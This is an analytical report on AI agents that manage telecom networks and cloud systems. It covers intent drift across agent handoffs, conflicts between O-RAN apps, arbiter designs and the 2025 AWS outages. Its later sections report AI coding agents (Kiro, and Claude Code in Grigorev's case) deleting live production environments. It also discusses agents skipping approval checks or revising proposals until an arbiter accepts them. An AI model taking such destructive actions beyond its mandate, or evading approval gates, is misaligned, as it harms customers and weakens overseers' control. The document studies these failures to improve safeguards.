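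**Priorities should be explicit.** Hossain and Aljoby's system resolves conflicts in a fixed order. A rule that blocks traffic for security wins over one that forwards it or speeds it up. Otherwise the more specific rule wins, then the one with the higher priority number, and if there is still a tie, the operator decides. This has the advantage that anyone can predict the result. But if someone blocked a range of addresses years ago and a video service now uses it, the old rule wins and the video stays blocked. The system logs the losing rule but doesn't have to tell the user about it. Strict rankings also ignore amounts, so a tiny gain for the first item can justify a large loss for the second. The written Seattle version avoids some of this by guaranteeing other users a minimum. Priorities are harder still to handle when several agents each have their own.

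**Reading the request back to the operator before acting** is the most direct way to catch a wrong meaning, but its usefulness depends on what the operator is shown. "You want to prioritize video in downtown Seattle. Proceed?" only repeats the ambiguity, while thousands of lines of configuration are too much for anyone to check. A useful read-back describes consequences, such as "On weekday evenings, other downloads in these 40 cells may slow from 12 to 2 Mbps. Emergency calls keep their reserved capacity." This would remind an operator who had forgotten about other users.

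Neither these experiments nor TenneT's user study of GridOptions measured how often operators notice a wrong read-back. Soliman and colleagues write that their agent asks a person before any change that could affect the network. In their published pseudocode, however, the agent runs each tool before the safety check that leads to that question, so a tool could change a setting before the operator has a chance to refuse.

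Networks change constantly, so a correct translation of an intent into network configuration may be wrong a few months later. Continuous checking after deployment catches this better than any test beforehand, though how much it catches depends on what it measures.

### Does assurance measure only what someone wrote down?

The most serious objection to intent-based management is that assurance compares the network with the text of the intent, so if the text is wrong, the system will keep the network in the wrong state. In the example with 70 viewers, assurance would report 100% every evening. If an engineer changed the settings by hand to let everyone watch, the system might treat the change as drift and undo it.

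One reply is that people are still in the outer loop. Clemm and colleagues expect operators to judge whether an intent has had the desired effect, which is a broader question than whether the network complies with it. But they also want results reported in the terms of the intent. Such reports are easier to read, but they omit whatever the intent left out, so the report on the 56 satisfied viewers doesn't mention the other 14.

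Another reply is to measure value as well as technical performance. Njah and colleagues separate technical indicators, such as delay and availability, from indicators of what the network is worth to its users and owners, such as cost, energy efficiency and compliance. An operator in Seattle could add complaints and canceled contracts. These would probably reveal the refused viewers, but they arrive late and have many other causes, and someone still has to choose which indicators to include.

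A third option is to look for harm that nobody predicted. Clemm and colleagues recommend automatic detection of unintended or abnormal behavior, and a way to return to an earlier safe state. A sudden jump in refused sessions on the day of deployment would stand out even if no target covered them. Detection works best for large, abrupt changes, and would miss a slow decline or a problem that already existed when the system learned what was normal.

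The objection is right about the inner loop, and the replies answer it only in part. Probably the most useful single step is to measure the effects on people who give way as carefully as the effects on those who benefit, using data the network operator already has.

Hossain and Aljoby acknowledge that their system checks whether the network still carries out the recorded intents but does not look for behavior that no one asked for.

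### Human review and handoffs between agents in two 2026 drafts

Two Internet-Drafts from the summer of 2026 address what happens when language models handle these requests. Internet-Drafts are working papers with no formal standing.

#### Review by an operator

*A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) starts from the problem that a recommendation can be correctly formatted and still be unsafe. The model may have used old measurements, misread a local policy, changed the wrong part of the network or ignored planned maintenance. Some of what an operator knows, such as a promise to one customer, may not be in any database.

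One proposal uses a fixed sequence in which software first checks the format of every configuration. Each agent has its own account and permissions, so an agent that adjusts video queues could be blocked from changing anything else. An operator then sees the recommendation with its reasons, a confidence score, and a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted. The operator can approve, reject, modify or defer it. The system records that decision, the data behind the recommendation and the command it finally carried out.

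The permissions are the strongest part of this proposal because they work even when the operator is tired or in a hurry. The confidence score is the weakest part, and Cui and colleagues write that such scores are not enough by themselves. They leave open how to present risk, when to require a second approval, how to keep people from simply trusting the machine, and how to make review more than a formality. The draft describes what an operator should see, but there is no evidence yet on whether this would help operators catch more mistakes.

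#### Requests that change along the way

An intent may pass through several agents before it reaches any equipment. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, examine how the intent can change on the way. They use "drift" more broadly than RFC 9315 does, to include changes in meaning from one agent to the next.

In the Seattle case, a first agent might summarize the written request as "video first downtown on weekday evenings" and drop the 2 Mbps floor. A second agent makes a plan from the summary, and a third turns the plan into valid commands. Without the floor, other users' connections slow to almost nothing, even though every message was well formed and no agent was hostile. The draft also covers deliberate attacks, in which an agent alters the instructions or a malicious program pretends to speak for the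 operator. Encrypting the links does not protect against an agent that is authorized to read and rewrite each message.

Jiang and colleagues' security draft recommends sending the original limits along with the instructions until they are executed. An agent that rewrites a request may narrow what the request permits but never widen it. Intermediate checks can catch problems early, but the final check before execution must compare the actual command with the original limits, and nothing should be able to bypass it.

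This would have kept the 2 Mbps minimum in writing, but enforcing it would require predicting how each command affects other users' connections. Enforcing BCOOLER's limits on sensor readings also requires prediction. A limit on the commands themselves, such as "never change the emergency queue", can be enforced without it.

The draft also distinguishes a violated limit from a missing check. If other users get 0.5 Mbps, the measurements show the violation. If an agent never asked for the operator's approval, the measurements may look normal, and an auditor will find the gap only with a list of the checks that should have taken place. An agent can easily miss this step if it decides when to ask for approval. The equipment that receives the command could instead require proof of approval before acting.

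## Mobile networks run by several agents at once

In a mobile network, several agents with their own goals can work side by side and adjust the same antennas, whereas the agents in the previous section's handoff problem pass one request along a chain. Mobile networks are a well-studied case because a newer network design lets operators combine control software from competing vendors.

### Apps from different vendors

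The radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas that phones connect to and the computers that run those antennas. Operators have usually bought the equipment and its control software together from one vendor. An open RAN uses standard interfaces specified by an industry group, the O-RAN Alliance, so operators can add control apps from other companies.

These apps run on two controllers and differ mainly in speed. An xApp repeats its control loop every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, while an rApp's loop takes longer than a second (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*). For example, an xApp might divide a cell's capacity among its users, and an rApp might decide which cells to switch off at night.

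Apps from different vendors typically share no information with each other, according to *QACM* (2024). Some apps are learned controllers, but many that researchers have tested follow simple formulas. Conflicts occur with both kinds but are harder to foresee with learned apps.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict:

- **Direct:** two apps set the same parameter. One gives a group of priority users 60% of a cell's capacity, and the other gives them 50%.
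- **Indirect:** two apps set different parameters that have a known effect on the same thing. In an example from *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023), one app tilts an antenna and another changes the offset that determines when phones switch cells. Both move the boundary between the two cells.
- **Implicit:** two apps affect each other through a link that nobody has identified. An energy-saving app might lower a cell's power, for instance, so that phones at its edge lose their connections. A second app, which manages the switching between cells, then keeps adjusting its own settings to fix a problem they did not cause.

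An implicit conflict becomes an indirect one once engineers discover the link, so the classification depends partly on how well the operator understands the network. Conflicts can also arise between controllers. If two neighboring controllers assign a phone to different cells, they may hand it back and forth.

### Two agents and one sleeping cell

Suppose cells A and B cover the same district and can each carry 100 Mbps. On a quiet evening A carries 25 Mbps and B carries 65. One of B's users is a remote-controlled rescue robot that needs an average delay below 30 ms. In a simple queueing model with these made-up numbers, the delay is

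$$\text{delay}=\frac{5\text{ ms}}{1-\text{load}}$$

which rises steeply as the cell fills up. The energy-saving agent switches off any cell with a load below 30%. The load-balancing agent acts when a cell goes above 80%. It wakes a sleeping neighbor and moves users there until the busy cell is back at 65%.

| Time | Action | Load on A | Load on B | Robot's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | None | 25% | 65% | 14 ms |
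| 0 s | Energy-saving agent switches A off | off | 90% | 50 ms |
| 30 s | Load-balancing agent wakes A and moves users back | 25% | 65% | 14 ms |
| 60 s | Energy-saving agent switches A off again | off | 90% | 50 ms |

The robot's delay exceeds its limit half the time, and the operator saves at most half the energy it expected to. Neither agent has broken its own rules, and each agent's log would contain only correct decisions.

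Both agents control whether A is on, so the conflict is direct. A detector that compares only simultaneous commands would miss it, because the agents' commands come 30 seconds apart. The harm also appears in B, a cell the energy-saving agent never adjusts. A better rule would add the two cells' loads before switching A off. The sum is 90%, so A would stay on until B's load fell to 55%, when B could carry all the traffic with a delay of 25 ms.

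### Measured damage

Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, ran an app that maximizes speed together with one that saves energy. Alone, the speed app delivered a median of about 4 Mbps, and the energy app used only about 5 of the cell's 50 blocks of radio capacity. Together they delivered about half that speed and used more capacity than the energy app did alone. The researchers also report losses of up to 30% from conflicting goals, and a 16% loss of speed even between apps with similar goals. They ran these experiments on Colosseum, an emulator that connects real radios by cable and imitates the signal's path through the air.

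Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) used real phones and radio transmission in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*. Their network had two slices, virtual networks that each get a share of a cell's capacity. One app favored the slice with more phones, the other split capacity evenly, and both recalculated every 10 seconds. With one phone in each slice, the two apps computed the same split. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the first app's formula gave that slice 58% of the capacity and the second's gave it 50%.

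This modest disagreement made the connection unstable for all three phones. In one run, a phone's speed repeatedly more than doubled and then fell back. The eight-point difference between the apps seems too small to explain such a large swing, so something else in the test network probably amplified it. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the speed was 2.96 Mbps. It fell by 78%, to 0.65 Mbps, in ten further runs in which the controller always rejected the second app's conflicting commands. Average speed rose by only 6%, which is small compared with the differences between runs.

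Counts of conflicts are less informative than measurements of speed. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) logged 147 direct, 49 indirect and 11 implicit conflicts in 17 minutes on a network with five phones. But they had designed the conflicts in advance. One app gave each of three slices about a third of the capacity, while another guaranteed 40% to one phone in each slice. Every time the second app acted, it exceeded all three slice limits and guaranteed a total of 120% of the cell's capacity. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the implicit conflicts may have been ordinary changes in traffic, and they did not measure any effect on users.

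More worryingly, they found that slices used more than their configured maximum 39% of the time in one stretch of nearly ten minutes, because the base station's software treated the maximum as a relative weight instead of a ceiling. An arbiter that approved commands based on those limits would have wrongly assumed that the base station enforced them.

Even apps that cooperate can briefly harm service. *A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* (2026) paired an xApp with an rApp that switched cells off at quiet times, in an emulated test with data from a real operator. It reports up to 57% better energy efficiency at low load. When traffic grew, the service-quality score dropped to about 75%, then recovered to about 96% as the apps switched cells back on.

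### Finding conflicts before they do harm

Detecting a direct conflict is fairly easy if every command passes through one component that compares their targets. Detecting an indirect one also requires a list of the parameters that affect each other. *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023) uses such a list to catch these conflicts before the commands take effect. Implicit conflicts aren't on any list, so the operator can usually find them only from their effects.

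Another approach is to test each app alone and estimate what would happen if several ran together. In their 2026 study, Brach del Prever and colleagues start from the fact that the latest command on a shared parameter stays in force until the next one. If app $i$ sends a command every $\tau_i$ seconds, its share of influence is roughly

$$w_i=\frac{1/\tau_i}{\sum_j 1/\tau_j}$$

An app that acts every 0.1 seconds has 98% of the influence over a parameter it shares with an app that acts every 5 seconds. Without an arbiter, the faster app prevails even if the slower one protects an emergency service. Brach del Prever and colleagues report accurate forecasts for two conflicting xApps on Colosseum.

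The method assumes that each app behaves much the same whether or not the other is running. The two-cell example violates that assumption. If the load-balancing agent had been tested alone on that evening's traffic, it would never have acted, because B stayed at 65%.

### Four ways to resolve them

The methods lead to different results in the two-cell example, and researchers have tested most of them only in simulation:

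| Method | Result in the example | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | With energy first, A stays off and the robot's delay stays at 50 ms; with load balancing first, A stays on | Real phones and radio |
| Shared utility function | Depends on how much a millisecond of delay counts against energy | Simulation |
| Negotiation | The agents could agree to switch A off once B falls to 55% | A theoretical example and simulation |
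| Central arbiter | Blocks the switch-off because it predicts a delay of 50 ms | Simulation and an industry demonstration |

**Fixed priority** has the best experimental support, since Sultana and colleagues used it in their successful runs. It is also easy to predict. But it stops the oscillation without checking whether the resulting state is good. If energy saving has priority, the network is more stable but the service is worse, because the robot's delay is over the limit all the time instead of half the time.

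A **shared utility function** scores every outcome on one scale. Suppose a sleeping cell earns 1 point and each millisecond above the robot's limit subtracts $w$ points. Switching A off then scores $1-20w$, and leaving it on scores 0. A stays on if $w$ is greater than 0.05. The operator has to choose $w$, and the facility managers who worked on BCOOLER found such choices very hard.

*Joint Optimisation of Load Balancing and Energy Efficiency for O-RAN Deployments* (2025) combines both goals in one system, which predicts whether switching off radio units would leave the load unbalanced. The paper relies on 4.26 million simulated snapshots of networks with only four to six radio units. Brach del Prever and colleagues (2024) argue that one program could not control thousands of components in real time because there are too many combinations. Ericsson proposes a compromise in which separate rApps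 keep their own goals and a coordinating agent uses a utility function to settle conflicts.

**Negotiation** looks for a setting that benefits every app. *Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN* (2023) uses bargaining theory, in which a standard rule is to maximize the product of the two sides' gains. Say an energy app asks for 5 blocks of capacity and a speed app for 40. If each gains one point for every block that the result $x$ moves away from the other's request, the rule is

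$$\max_x\;(x-5)(40-x)$$

and the answer is 22.5 blocks. Unlike a utility function, this rule needs no exchange rate between energy and speed, because doubling one side's points does not change the answer. It does give vendors a reason to exaggerate. If the energy app treated anything above 20 blocks as worthless, the answer would fall to 12.5. Users whom no app represents, such as the robot, also have no say unless someone adds their needs as a constraint.

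The bargaining method was tested only on a theoretical example. *QACM* adds minimum service requirements for each app, but its tests were simulations with a simplified model of the network.

A **central arbiter** reviews commands and decides which may proceed. The most detailed recent design comes from Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*. Their arbiter does not intervene in every conflict, since some disappear without help. In their example, one app raises a cell's power by 1 dB and another lowers it by 1 dB, so the predicted signal stays the same. The weakest user's signal must be at least −95 dBm (values closer to zero are stronger), and past predictions were off by up to 3.36 dB in nearly all cases. That gives three ranges:

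| Predicted signal | Decision |
|---|---|
| −91.64 dBm or stronger | Let both commands through |
| Between −98.36 and −91.64 dBm | Hold back the power cut and wait for new measurements |
| Weaker than −98.36 dBm | Intervene |

If the uncertainty lasts too long, the arbiter allows only the part of the power reduction that is safe under the pessimistic prediction. At −92.5 dBm, that is 14% of the reduction the energy app requested.

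In a simulated network with 13 base stations and 117 devices, the method reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%. Energy efficiency was 2.6% higher than without conflict resolution and about the same as with fixed priority. The method also limits how often the arbiter wrongly allows a harmful pair of commands, for example to 5%. This limit holds only if future prediction errors resemble past ones, which is least likely during unusual events such as storms or equipment failures.

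### The TM Forum demonstration

In June 2026 TM Forum, the association behind the autonomy levels, showed an arbiter for whole networks at a trade fair in Copenhagen. The project, "Conflict management in intent-based networks – Phase II", combined Ericsson's service platform with Amazon software that uses language models. *Red Hat and Ericsson tackle conflict in multivendor autonomous networks* (Le Maistre, 2026) draws on interviews with participants from those two companies and describes the scenario as a network slice for emergency services in Stockholm.

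TM Forum gives an example of a customer's request, a slice on the street Lidingövägen for 20 robots with a delay under 50 ms. An agent translates the request into standard orders. If the network cannot meet it in full without breaking existing promises, the system offers alternatives. The same arbiter also reviews changes that other agents propose:

1. Each agent registers which parts of the network it may change and which services its changes could affect.
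2. An agent proposes an action, such as switching off a cell.
3. The arbiter works out which customers and services the action would affect and compares the result with current commitments and the operator's rules.
4. It approves, rejects or defers the action, or asks for a different one. Approval can come with a time limit or with conditions for undoing the change.
5. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and can submit a revised proposal without human involvement.
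6. The system can record each decision along with the rules and evidence behind it.

In the two-cell example, the arbiter would reject the energy-saving agent's proposal because of the robot's delay limit, and the agent could then propose a later time. This check happens before any harm occurs. It can also catch actions that are safe individually but unsafe in a particular order.

The demonstration shows that products from several companies can exchange these messages in a prepared scenario. TM Forum's account contains no measurements of how many conflicts the arbiter caught or missed, how many harmless actions it blocked, or how long each check took, which matters because an xApp may act many times a second. The project team writes that the framework could help operators save more than 30% of operating costs, but this is a projection of what further automation might bring.

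The arbiter also depends on a map of which settings affect which services, so an implicit conflict could pass the check. Automatic resubmission increases that risk, because an agent that revises its proposal until the arbiter accepts it may end up with an action whose harm the arbiter cannot predict. Similarly, a search for the lowest predicted energy use tends to find cases where the model is wrong. An operator could limit the number of attempts and send repeatedly rejected proposals to a person.

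### What operators let agents do in late 2026

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, which uses Google's Gemini models, has been running in the company's live network in Germany since November 2025, according to Geelen's *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*. One of its agents searches public sources for upcoming events. Another checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowds and recommends changes. A third carries out the changes and records the results.

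The system started more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. For the 2026 Carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites near about 130 events and adjusted the five that reached peak load. The company reported these numbers itself and gave no comparison to earlier years. Its estimates of the time saved differ. Geelen wrote at launch that the system had cut about an hour of work to a few minutes, while the later announcement describes a reduction from hours to around a minute.

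*Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the company is now extending agents to the rest of its network but will keep human approval for critical changes. At the rate of that first month, a person would have had to approve only three or four actions a day, even if all of them had counted as critical. Careful approval will become harder as the number of agents grows. The value of approval also depends on how the company defines "critical", because switching off cell A looks routine to anyone who does not know about the robot in cell B.

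#### Evidence of what an agent did

TM Forum has urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*). Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, describes the problem as proving what an agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. One TM Forum project is drafting guides and software components that check agents' critical actions against policy and keep evidence of them. TM Forum is also developing an AI governance certification with the consulting firm Accenture (Telecompaper, *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*).

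Separate logs are not enough when several agents share a network. In the two-cell example, an investigator would have to combine both agents' logs with B's delay measurements to see the cycle. Each log entry would also need to identify the agent responsible. According to Fierce Network's *NGMN: Agentic AI needs guardrails before it can run telco networks*, NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators, does not know how widely its members give agents their own identities.

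In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, the equipment makers Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung all say that operators must set the policies, permissions and audit trails. This is sensible, but it also suits the equipment makers, because it leaves much of the responsibility for a bad outcome with their customers.

#### Claims of Level 4

NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (August 2026) calls Level 4 the industry's next major target, which implies that most networks have not reached it. Operators in a survey by IBM and TM Forum rated themselves at 1.9 on average, and 6% reported Level 4. According to IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, 22% of executives expected to reach Level 4 within three years.

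Even the reported levels may be too high. An executive at Blue Planet, which sells network automation software, said in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* that operators publicly place themselves between Levels 3 and 4, but that one very large North American carrier had privately put itself between Levels 1 and 2. IBM and Blue Planet both sell to operators that want to automate further, so they benefit from the impression that much remains to be automated. Their claims are still consistent with TM Forum's validations of single scenarios.

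### No documented outage from a learned radio controller

None of these studies, company announcements or trade reports documents a learned radio controller causing a service failure on a public mobile network. Pearce's example of an agent that overstepped its limits involves an Australian government website.

This is only weak evidence that such controllers are safe. Most of the conflict experiments took place in simulators or laboratories, and the best-documented live system has made a modest number of changes. A failure like the one in the two-cell example would also be hard to recognize from outside. The robot's operator would notice only a poor connection, and the phone company's engineers would see only a busy cell that returned to normal 30 seconds later.

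## Two Amazon cloud outages: fixed automation and an AI agent

Cloud outages are better documented than faults in a mobile network, because many customers notice them at once and the provider sometimes explains what happened. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had two outages in late 2025. In October, conventional automation disrupted most services in a major region for more than 14 hours. In December, a single cost-tracking tool in mainland China went down after engineers let an LLM agent make changes. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether the agent was to blame.

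### How a database lost its address

The Domain Name System (DNS) works like an address book for the internet. To reach a service, a program looks up its name, receives one or more numerical addresses and connects to one of them. If the service's DNS record is empty, programs can't open new connections to it, even if the service is running normally.

This happened to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, requests to DynamoDB pass through a large fleet of load balancers, which spread the work over many servers. Load balancers break and AWS adds new ones, so the addresses keep changing. A service like this has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, far too many for people to update by hand. Two kinds of program do it instead:

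- The **Planner** monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers. For each of DynamoDB's names, it regularly writes a new plan that lists which load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get.
- Three **Enactors** in separate groups of data centers pick up the latest plan and write it into the DNS. They work independently, so that updates continue if one of them fails.

Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one last applied. It then works through the names one by one and tries again whenever another Enactor is busy with the same name. This usually takes little time, but on October 19 one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. The table shows what followed, with invented plan numbers:

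| Step | Enactor A (delayed) | Enactor B | Plan in DynamoDB's main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, then gets held up at other names | Idle | 99 |
| 2 | Still held up | Applies plan 120 to every name | 120 |
| 3 | Reaches the main record and writes plan 100 | Starts a clean-up of old plans | 100 |
| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 100 because it is far out of date | Empty |

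Both Enactors followed their rules. A's check was correct when A made it, and plan 100 was out of date when B deleted it. The deletion removed every address from the record at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a newer plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

The fault was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of two programs finished first. The automation followed rules that programmers had written and was not a learned controller, so no reward or training data played a part in the failure.

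If Enactor A had repeated its check just before writing, it would have discarded plan 100. A rule against deleting a plan that is in use would also have prevented the outage. A rule against publishing an empty record might be the most valuable safeguard, because programmers could have written it without foreseeing this race. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised that, before turning them back on, it would fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans.

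### From an empty record to a 14-hour outage

Engineers restored the DNS records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the way through the outage. They spent most of the remaining time working on systems that could not recover by themselves.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's main record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the DNS as the source |
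| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair important internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | All DNS records are back, but new virtual servers still cannot start |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new requests and begin restarting the software that manages physical servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | Virtual servers begin to start again, many without a working network connection |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers |
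| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off the automatic failover of load balancers |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | Server launches are back to normal |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main outage ends |

Virtual servers that were already running kept working. To start new ones, AWS uses management software that holds a "lease" on each physical server and renews it every few minutes. A physical server without a lease cannot accept new virtual servers. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the first phase of the outage.

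When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out before it could complete them. Suppose an attempt expires after five minutes and the queue takes ten minutes to clear. Each attempt that joins the back of the queue expires before its turn comes, and its retry joins the back again, so the software can stay busy without making any progress. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and engineers tried several remedies before limiting new requests and restarting machines to clear the queues.

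Next, the system that sends network settings to new servers built up a large backlog. Load balancers put new machines into service before their settings had arrived, so health checks on those machines alternated between failing and passing, although the machines were fine. Software removed the machines from DNS after each failure and put them back after each pass. This additional work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more working capacity out of service.

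As in a power-grid cascade, the protections spread the failure by working as designed. Turning one of them off finally resolved the connection errors. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover. It is also adding tests of the lease recovery process and a limit on incoming work based on queue length.

The outage does not show that AWS should have left DNS management to people. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes Roman Siewko, a consultant who put availability over the preceding year at 99.84%. That equals about 14 hours of downtime, roughly the length of this outage, so there must have been very little other downtime that year.

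### Weaknesses that a learned controller would inherit

The damage came from the software around the Planner's plans, not from the plans themselves, so a better method of choosing load balancers would not have prevented the outage. A learned controller in the same position would depend on similar software.

**Hidden dependencies.** The three Enactors ran in separate locations, but they worked on the same records, and one inconsistent state stopped them all. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, also could not use a common type of login to run queries anywhere in the world, because Redshift looked up their user groups through a system in Virginia. Using several copies of a controller, or several neural networks as in BCOOLER, protects only against faults they do not share.

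A safety check may no longer be valid if the system changes between the check and the action. Human approval carries the same risk. An operator might approve an agent's plan at 9:00, when a backup server is running, and the agent might carry it out at 9:40, after the backup has failed. The operator's log would still record the action as properly approved. Repeating the check immediately before the action removes most of this risk, and an expiry time on the approval helps if nobody can repeat the check.

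AWS's engineers had to fix some of their own internal tools before they could make further progress. Many customers could not sign in to the AWS console until 1:25 a.m. or open a support case until 2:40 a.m. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but it relied on an account database that was returning invalid answers, which blocked legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass the database if it failed to respond, but not if it returned wrong information. The trigger for a fallback controller can have the same gap if it reacts to a crash or a missing response but accepts a plausible wrong value.

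### The Cost Explorer interruption

The December incident involved Kiro, an AI coding tool that can make changes as well as propose them. AWS launched Kiro in July 2025 and sells it to customers. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use it every week.

In February 2026 the Financial Times published an account citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes that account and Amazon's reply. Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the article appeared.

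| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A system that customers use | Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of two regions in mainland China |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error, in the form of a role with too many permissions |
| Part played by AI | Engineers let the agent work without intervention | A coincidence |
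| Other incidents | One more, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer | None at AWS |

Both accounts say that a cost-management service went down in December, that an AI tool was involved, and that the engineer using it had broader permissions than intended. Both also describe the effect as small. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were minor but "entirely foreseeable", and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries.

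Amazon openly disputes other points, but its statement neither confirmed nor denied the reported deletion, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes the event as a teardown and replacement with CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building systems from a written description, but gives no source for this detail. The deletion is therefore likely but rests on anonymous accounts.

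Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event in question took place elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was denying only that it happened in AWS.

Amazon's public statements also do not make clear what the engineer approved. Kiro asks for permission before every action by default, but users can change this. The engineer may have turned the requests off, or may have seen the deletion and approved it. In the first case, a stricter default might have helped. In the second, the approval step was in place but did not prevent the deletion.

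### Access control or the agent's judgment?

The December incident, as reported, required both excess permissions and a poor choice of action by the AI agent, although Amazon told the Financial Times that it was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". A narrower role would have blocked the command, and a more careful choice of action would have prevented the harm that day even with the excess permissions.

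Amazon's best argument is that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with none. This is true of the permissions, because an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by typing one wrong command. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, with or without AI.

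But whether something could happen is a different question from how often it does. A rough estimate of the number of accidents is

$$\text{accidents} = \text{changes}\times\text{share that are destructive}\times\text{share that the permissions let through}$$

Suppose engineers make 1,000 changes a month and one in 10,000 would wrongly destroy something. With unlimited permissions, they would cause one accident every ten months on average. If agents with the same permissions make 5,000 changes a month and one in 2,000 is destructive, they would cause 2.5 accidents a month, or 25 times as many. These numbers are made up, and agents could in reality cause fewer accidents than engineers. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish any counts.

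Access control is usually the better place to start because of the last factor in the formula. If permissions block every destructive change, neither people nor agents can cause an accident, and nobody has to predict what an agent will do. Amazon was right to fix the permissions. The agent's choice still matters, because an agent that often tries to delete working systems will eventually delete one that somebody forgot to protect.

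#### Inherited permissions

The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. This lets an agent do whatever its user needs without further setup. But a company grants permissions to a particular person partly because it trusts that person's judgment. It may let a senior engineer delete a production system, meaning one that customers are using, because it expects the engineer to do so only in rare circumstances, but an agent with the same permission lacks the engineer's experience.

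Giving agents separate accounts, as Cui and colleagues propose for network management, would avoid this. An agent could then read settings and restart a service freely, but a person would have to log in to delete anything in production.

#### Why an agent might delete a working system

Deleting and recreating an environment is often sensible. Cloud engineers commonly keep a written description of a system, and rebuilding from it can be faster and more reliable than searching for one wrong setting. Doing this in a test environment delays work by a few minutes, but in production, customers have no service until the rebuild is complete, and anything missing from the description is lost.

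An agent can therefore make this mistake in at least two ways. Its instructions may omit the requirement to keep the service running, which is a missing constraint, or it may misidentify the live system as a test environment, which is closer to a sensor fault. The public accounts of the Kiro incident are not detailed enough to distinguish between the two.

A better-documented case of the second type happened outside Amazon. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove. It erased the live system, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support, and said that letting the agent both prepare and carry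 out the changes had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

### Peer review and the March 2026 dispute

After the December incident, AWS introduced several safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Decoder argues that these measures cast doubt on the claim that the incident was simple user error. That argument is not very strong, since peer review is also a normal response to excessive permissions. The peer review requirement does suggest that AWS no longer thought one engineer was enough to supervise an agent.

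A second engineer would probably object to a plan to delete a live system if the request stated the plan clearly. But developers do not always make such checks. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells code-checking software, but the gap is large. Quinn adds that peer review requires people, and that Amazon had been laying them off. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026.

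A similar argument broke out in March 2026 over Amazon's shopping website. Roytburg describes four severe incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting the document was written for. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

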